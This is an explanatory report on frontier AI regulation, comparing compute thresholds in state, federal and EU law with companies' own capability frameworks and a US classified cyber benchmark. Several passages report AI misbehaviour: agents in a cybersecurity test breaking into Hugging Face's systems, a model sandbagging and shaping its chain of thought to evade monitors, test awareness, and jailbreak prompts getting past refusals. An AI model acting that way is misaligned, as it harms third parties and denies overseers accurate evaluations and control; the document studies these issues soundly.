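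These duties would themselves take effect in stages. If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, a new Commerce Department official would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and large developers would have needed a framework and an auditor by 1 March 2028. The deadline for very large developers would have been a year after the department licensed the first outside body able to do the work. Nobody can predict that date, because the bodies would have to be set up, show that they were independent of the industry, and get a licence.

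The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. This power would still cover only models trained with enough compute, so a model with Heron's 3 × 10^25 operations would fall outside it even if it were the best in the world at break-ins.

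By December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier bills, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, and two stricter new bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Unlike the July bill, which would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, none of the three overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest but criticise its timetable, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would be eight times bigger by then.

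### Regulating the company

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare startups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million to meet objections, according to a committee analysis, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

The revenue test is easy to apply, but it can delay duties until long after a model's release. For example, a startup might earn $200 million in 2027, release a model above the 10^26 threshold on 1 February 2028 and earn $900 million that year. In Illinois it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029. The framework duty would apply from that date, eleven months after the release, and the startup would have to hire an auditor from 1 April. A laboratory funded by investors and without sales could stay in the lower level indefinitely, however powerful its models.

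Enforcement is also weak at the lower level. Under the Illinois statute, only large developers face the main penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small frontier developer that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but does not face those penalties.

In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating mainly companies rather than individual models, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year of spending on AI research and development. Many practices that matter for safety apply across a whole company, such as how well it guards its model weights or what it lets its own AI agents do. A company-based rule could cover all of these at once, and nobody would have to decide whether a modified model was a new one.

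The FRONTIER Act takes up part of this idea. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said that tying coverage to research spending would keep smaller innovators out of "unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A spending test covers a heavily funded laboratory earlier than a revenue test alone would, and the bill would check both figures every month. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds and have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a laboratory with $3 billion of spending and no sales would still be exempt from the framework duty.

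A purely company-based rule can miss a powerful model built by a small firm, as the California report illustrated with DeepSeek. Transformer makes a related objection to using money or user numbers to choose which models to test. Both track a model's performance less closely than training compute does, and regulators can count users only after release, which may be too late.

### The case for a compute line

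Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds. They start from scaling laws, which are findings that a model's prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way as developers increase training compute. Lower error tends to come with more ability. More ability brings more risk because people can misuse the model for harder tasks and because more people come to rely on it.

Each step in that argument is weaker than the one before. The link from compute to prediction error is well measured, the link from error to particular abilities is looser, and the link from ability to harm depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept this, calling compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

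They still prefer compute, mainly for practical reasons. It can be predicted before training starts, as it was for Heron. It is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold mostly exempts small companies.

A compute threshold is also harder to evade than it looks. If the design and training method stay the same, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model, which is more or less what the regulator wanted. Transformer adds that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model in secret, since it would have to lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught.

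Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should be the first filter and that tests of a model's abilities should determine its safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Koessler also co-wrote, reaches the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that developers could remove any that proved unnecessary.

SB 53 is close to this design. It mainly requires companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations to assess and disclose its risks. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down models above the threshold.

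### How a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C*₀ operations today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year, 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. In a little over two years, it would be possible to train a model of that ability without crossing even the EU's line.

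Three is a reasonable guess for *g*. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range was wide, from five to fourteen months, or a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. A group at MIT argued in 2025 that much of the measured gain appears only in very large models. If so, small developers are catching up more slowly than the average suggests.

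Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as gradual. That is true by this industry's standards, but a threefold gain each year would be fast in most others. California's law is less than a year old, and at that rate the compute needed for a given level of performance will have fallen by about two-thirds by the law's first anniversary.

Some improvements add very little to the compute count. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, that would be equivalent to using 1.9 × 10^26 to 7.6 × 10^26 operations. If the extra work added the usual 1% to the model's training compute, the total counted under the law would still round to 3.8 × 10^25.

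Distillation opens a wider gap between training compute and capability. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model to imitate the answers. The small model picks up much of the large one's skill without repeating the computation that produced it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models distilled from its much larger R1. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the American threshold, and that count excludes the compute used to train the large model it imitates.

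The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. California's legislators, by contrast, narrowed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold. In Illinois, a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. If the developer distils a dangerous frontier model into a cheap model, the statute encourages but does not require the developer to report serious incidents involving the cheap model.

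The compute a model uses when it answers, which did not count in Heron's case either, can also make a large difference. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the 405-billion-parameter model writes a short answer of 1,000 tokens, it performs about 8 × 10^14 operations. If it first spends a million tokens reasoning, it performs about a thousand times as many and may solve a problem it otherwise could not. Transformer suggests adding this compute to the threshold, but that is awkward to do in advance because customers partly decide how long the model works.

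A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models over time. As chips get cheaper and companies build more data centres, a training run that was exceptional in 2023 becomes routine. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the later ones will be well behind the leading models of their time. By 2030, the same threshold could impose paperwork on dozens of unremarkable models while missing a distilled one that can help with a cyberattack.

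### Moving the line

A legislature could let an official adjust the compute threshold, but it's not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler see reasons for both. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they make dangerous abilities possible with less compute. Experience might justify raising it, if models just above the threshold turn out to be harmless or if it covers too many small companies.

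Legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends legislators an annual report with recommendations. Illinois will get similar advice from its emergency management agency, starting in 2029.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could have raised the compute threshold but not lowered it. The bill required officials to set the level that best captured the models and developers posing catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. Those advances may well make a lower threshold necessary, but officials would have had no power to set one. The sponsors seem to have worried more about covering too many companies than too few.

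In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic and that set its training compute threshold at 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". This is plausible if the threshold never changes, because training runs are growing quickly, but it supports updating the threshold as much as starting with a higher one.

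### Does the drift defeat the purpose?

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which Ball wrote for Hyperdimensional in spring 2024, compares compute thresholds with American bank regulation, which is stricter for larger banks. Banks generally want to grow, so they accept the stricter rules that come with success. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, and AI companies want to get the same result with less of it even when no law gives them a reason to. One of Ball's examples is a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters.

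Ball argues that this creates a dilemma. If regulators raise the threshold to keep up with the leading developers, the rules cover only a few large companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities without oversight. If regulators leave the threshold where it is, it eventually covers much of the industry. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, also argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete.

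Transformer defended compute thresholds in autumn 2024, arguing that they only need to catch a dangerous ability when it first appears, and that the most capable language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. On this view, it does not matter much that a small model can match last year's leader, because regulators will already have seen what that leader could do. It also argues that the threshold should rise with each generation that proves harmless, and that somebody has to pick which models to test because testing every new model would be far too expensive for startups.

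The claim about the largest runs is still broadly right, but it's less secure than it was in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because it had put more effort into later stages of training. Epoch AI expected this to be an exception, but a regulator that looked only for the largest run would have picked GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. This is a reason to set the threshold far enough below the largest runs to cover both models.

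Ball's first option is also less bad than it sounds if the aim is early warning. A threshold that covers only the largest developers will catch most new dangers, as long as those developers are the first to build models that pose them. It will not stop the dangers from spreading, because a rule set at 10^26 operations does nothing once a small company can build a model that helps people make weapons. The defence does not address this problem, and Transformer openly leaves the long-term question aside.

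One of Ball's premises has also weakened. In 2024, Ball could cite the lack of obvious harm from advanced AI as a reason not to burden so much of the industry. Ziosi reports that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

The two sides disagree less than their articles' titles suggest. Ball would still allow reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and Heim and Koessler would not use compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. The three state laws mostly require reports and plans. They leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, which must define in its framework what level of ability would make a model dangerous.

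## Capability thresholds set by AI companies

Most leading AI companies define dangerous levels of ability through if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or developing it further. For example, if a model could help a biology student make a weapon, the company must first have filters that block such requests and enough security to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights.

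A capability threshold doesn't require anyone to predict when an ability will arrive or how much training compute will produce it, but the company needs a test that detects the ability in time.

Anthropic published the first policy setting capability thresholds in September 2023, drawing on an idea developed with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and finds conditions for halting development in eight of them, but not in those from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

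### One threshold, from threat to safeguard

The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The threat was that attackers could use the model to break into well-protected computer systems, or that it could do so without anyone asking.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two testable ways a model can meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The other is to devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

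OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that let a web page run commands on the computer that opened it.

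A company also needs a margin, because a test may underestimate what a model can do and because the model may improve before the next test. Anthropic's 2023 policy put numbers on this. It measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and the tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. A model that just passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be short of the danger by

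6 / 4 = 1.5

That factor of 1.5 had to cover everything the test missed. This is a small margin, since Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. Anthropic also planned to retest every three months to catch such gains. But in a 2024 review of its own compliance, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict that margin with confidence.

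OpenAI used a simpler margin for Astra by acting before it was certain of the model's capability level. On 7 August, after a few days of testing, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network access, and monitored all work in which Astra could act as an agent. On 1 September, it firmly concluded that Astra was Critical.

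OpenAI released the model two days later, after deciding that its safeguards were good enough, and limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve attempts still got past the model, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters, monitoring and closer checks on risky accounts.

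The sequence took 27 days from the first public warning to release, which is faster than legislatures usually act. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests used to decide the case, and judged its own safeguards sufficient.

### The frameworks in late 2026

| Company | Current framework found in its published documents | What a dangerous ability leads to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards before release at "High"; safeguards during development as well at "Critical" |
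| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Stronger security and limits on deployment |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A published assessment of risk, and safeguards that Anthropic judges adequate |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. In self-improvement, it reaches High if its effect is roughly the same as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

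Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. The company runs early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching one. The April 2026 revision added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and a stricter security standard. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that revision, welcomes both changes but calls the new section on governance thin and criticises the company's continued reliance on its own judgment.

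Anthropic's policy was the clearest example of an if-then commitment until it changed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, which now contain most of the pairings of abilities with safeguards. Anthropic itself promises to produce a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models and explain why the safeguards are adequate. Outside experts must review some of the Risk Reports.

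This is closer to a safety case, in which an operator in a hazardous industry argues that its operations are safe, than to a tripwire. It can account for dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the thresholds. But it gives outsiders less to check, since "the risk is acceptable" is much harder to disprove than "the safeguard was in place".

### What the companies promised earlier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another leading developer passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise to stop.

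Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its test results were ambiguous, particularly in biology. Its models passed the quick tests easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and newer models had come out by the time the trials finished. Governments had not taken up the idea as Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were also probably beyond any single company.

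The first reason is a serious problem for every capability threshold, including ones a government might write. The last is more awkward for Anthropic, because a promise to stop unless a company can meet a standard is meant for the case where it can't. Anthropic answers that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

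In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI does not say whether the change will do good overall, which it thinks depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It values the new reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

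Some earlier changes were small but badly timed. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards modelled on biology laboratory safety levels. Anthropic called the revision minor, and eight days later announced that it was meeting the standard. In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, it had also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the testing worse.

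Anthropic has also tightened its safety policy. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state build weapons, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. In April 2026, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Another update that month confirmed that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a requirement to pause.

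OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with appropriate protections, having previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. The difference is partly in terminology. The old rating applied to a model after its safeguards, whereas High now describes the capability itself, so a High model with good safeguards might have qualified for release under either version. A more substantial change is a new clause under which OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

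OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk, and said it would handle political manipulation through monitoring and its terms of use. In August 2026, it promised to revise the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs a broader approach than the current framework because developing and testing models internally has itself become more dangerous.

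Google DeepMind also warned, in the February 2025 version of its framework, that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In practice, companies have often made safeguards conditional on both the model being dangerous and rivals being careful. In a close race, rivals may stop being careful just as the model becomes dangerous.

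### How the triggers have worked

| Date | Model | Threshold | What decided the case | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's for help with weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic could not rule it out | In place at release |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High for biology | Precaution, without firm evidence | In place at release |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's for automating entry-level AI research | Anthropic judged it not crossed, but hard to rule out | Public risk report five days after release |
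| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical for cybersecurity | New attacks on hardened systems | In place at release |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's High for AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own assessment | In place at release |

Anthropic's threshold in the first case was the ability to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards on the day of release without having determined that the threshold had been crossed.

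It could do so quickly because it had been preparing. Seven months earlier, it had published plans for filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower review of suspicious conversations, rapid fixes when someone finds a way past the filters, and tighter control of access to the weights.

OpenAI's first High rating in biology followed the same pattern. In June 2025, it described the safeguards it was preparing for models approaching the threshold. In July, it applied them to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. Google DeepMind took a similar step in August 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction and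 added protections as a precaution.

In these cases the companies acted before they had proof, which is encouraging. The Astra case is the strongest evidence, because the safeguards in the other cases may have required little sacrifice. Blocking questions about pathogens loses a company few customers. In the Astra case, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after an earlier security incident, then held back its largest training run until 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

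Claude Opus 4.6 is a more ambiguous case. If a model could automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to set out the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but admitted that the judgment was becoming more subjective than it liked. It still wrote a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to an unredacted version, and Anthropic had given METR a revised text by early March. The promise therefore led to some real scrutiny, but Anthropic published the report only after it had released the model.

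OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the release, describes it as the first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met it earlier. Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, praises the company for admitting the result but doubts that its extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

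A list like this is biased because it includes only the threshold crossings that companies noticed.

One clear failure also happened below the top threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the models responsible had a lower rating. The company reserved its strictest controls on development for Critical models, and before the incident it did not monitor every training run and test in which models could use tools. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the break-in, but those safeguards were not protecting the research environment where it happened. The models were able to do this damage before reaching the threshold that required the strongest protection.

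### What the tests can miss

A test can stop being informative when models get too good at it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the benchmark could not distinguish it from a model twice as capable. OpenAI's newer set of 20 flaws will also go out of date once descriptions of them appear in training data. Experts can keep inventing harder problems, but that takes time, and a developer under pressure to release may have little.

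Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Even a thorough test of Heron on its release date would have missed the skill at break-ins that testers found a year later, so a company that never retested the model would not have discovered it.

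A newer difficulty is that models can often tell when somebody is testing them. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors catching it. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there.

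In OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was less inclined than its predecessor to break security rules. Hiding an ability when instructed to is also very different from deciding to hide one. However, Astra's system card reported more signs that the model was aware of being tested and, in some tests, greater success at evading the monitors. Some of its biology test scores also fell slightly. Mowshowitz worries that this could be sandbagging, though an ordinary fluctuation would look the same. A low score used to be fairly good evidence that a model lacked an ability, but it is becoming less reliable.

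The same difficulty affects tests of whether a model is safe to trust. In October 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's latest risk report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the resulting risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to training that makes models well behaved, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on material left out of the public version, it also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

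If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, it will stop being safe as they grow. Worryingly for capability thresholds, the tests meant to detect that point are becoming less reliable at the same time.

Outside testing can reveal weak safeguards before a model is released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by a biosecurity group that got access to the model three weeks before its release. With the separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused one type of harmful request. OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request in that test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably have had some protection anyway. But a second layer of defence had largely failed for one kind of misuse, and outside testers reported the failure. Their final report came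 four days before the release, which would have left little time for a harder repair.

### Who can hold a company to its promise

A company's threshold has no waiting period or exemption for older models unless the company writes one in. This is a large advantage when a danger appears suddenly. OpenAI could restrict Astra within hours of deciding that it might be Critical, whereas an official enforcing a statute would have needed legal authority, evidence and probably a hearing.

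The weakness is that the company can also change its mind within hours. It has commercial reasons to set the threshold high, to read a borderline result favourably, and to revise the policy when compliance gets expensive. Its staff may resist, if the right people are still there. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026, shortly before the Astra decision, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much the assessment changed, if at all.

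State law now provides part of the enforcement that company frameworks lacked. Since January 2026, a large developer that breaks a promise in its published framework or misleads the public about its compliance has risked violating California's SB 53 as well as damaging its reputation. New York and Illinois will soon have similar rules.

The California law holds a developer only to the current version of its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore raise a threshold, release a model that would have crossed the old one, and publish its reason afterwards. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to be covered, although the legal fees and reputational damage from a lawsuit would exceed the penalty.

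Vague wording also lets a company dispute what its own framework requires. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the California law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High for cybersecurity. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied any violation. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. A regulator would have to decide what the company meant, and the company can rewrite the wording at any time.

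The companies have also begun to separate their voluntary commitments from their legal obligations. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the California law in December 2025 and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework written to match the California law and the EU's code of practice. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its safety work, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. Companies may reasonably want a document that lawyers can defend, but their strongest commitments will probably end up in the voluntary policies, which are harder to enforce.

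Legal requirements can also influence which risks a company's tiers cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's code requires companies that sign it to consider all four. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list of severe risks a year earlier, and the code brought a version of it back, though OpenAI still decides how capable of manipulation a model must be before it moves up a tier.

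## Capability triggers set by governments

A company can rewrite its own capability threshold but not one set by a government. Governments don't build the models, however, so officials need some way to learn what a model can do, and legal authority to act on what they learn. The European Union has that authority and uses training compute to decide which models to examine. The United States has its own test of hacking ability, but no law requires anyone to submit a model for it.

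### The AI Act's mixed trigger

The legal test in Article 51 of the AI Act is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute is only evidence of such capabilities. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

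Heron, with 3 × 10^25 operations, falls under the ordinary notification procedure. Article 52 requires its developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or it becomes clear that the model will pass it. If that became clear on 10 August 2025, the notice was due by 24 August, more than five weeks before the release.

The developer can use the same notice to argue that Heron is an exception, for example by submitting test results in which Heron trails the best models by a wide margin. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer avoids the systemic-risk duties and has only the lighter ones that apply to all general-purpose models. Otherwise, the full duties stand. If the Commission accepts the argument and testers discover a year later that Heron can break into company networks, it would need another way to apply the systemic-risk duties.

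That other way is designation, which would also be the only route for the smaller version of Heron, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations. The Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which cover much more than dangerous abilities. They include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. A model with many business users could therefore be closer to designation than a more capable model with few users.

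Designation is also slower than the presumption. If the scientific panel issued an alert about the smaller Heron in December 2026 and the Commission designated it on 2 March 2027, the enforcement lag would be 17 months, against ten for the larger version. The developer could ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but only if it gave new reasons.

The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months (either can extend this by another three). Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 would bring in the smaller Heron without any testing, while raising it to 10^26 would lift the presumption from the larger one without any change to the model. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed officials only to raise the threshold.

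Maldonado, writing after Illinois passed its frontier law in July 2026, still gives the EU threshold as 10^25. By late 2026, no prominent case seems to have emerged of a provider successfully rebutting the presumption, or of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. The Commission has only been able to enforce these duties since August, so it's too early to conclude that these two routes don't work.

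The European definition is oddly relative, since it compares a model with the most advanced models of the time. Heron might match the best models in 2025 and be far behind them in 2027. Its help with breaking into a computer system would be just as useful to an attacker, unless defenders had used the better models to fix their software by then. There is less reason to expect defenses against biological weapons to improve in this way, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

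### A classified benchmark in the United States

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

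A participating developer first asks the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access.

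Everything the developer does in this process is voluntary. The order binds only the agencies, which had to build the benchmark and design the framework by 1 August. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing or preclearance requirement, and it creates no new civil liability, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*. A developer that never contacts the NSA breaks no law, so there is no enforcement date from which to calculate an enforcement lag.

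Such a benchmark should detect Heron's hacking ability, regardless of the model's training compute. But the order covers models under development, and Heron had been on sale for a year before anyone discovered the ability. The order has no procedure for retesting released models. It also doesn't cover a model that is poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

### What the framework contains

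The White House finished the framework by the deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Officials showed it to selected companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they intended to give details only to participants.

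Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form rather than early versions. Reviewing a model at that stage makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

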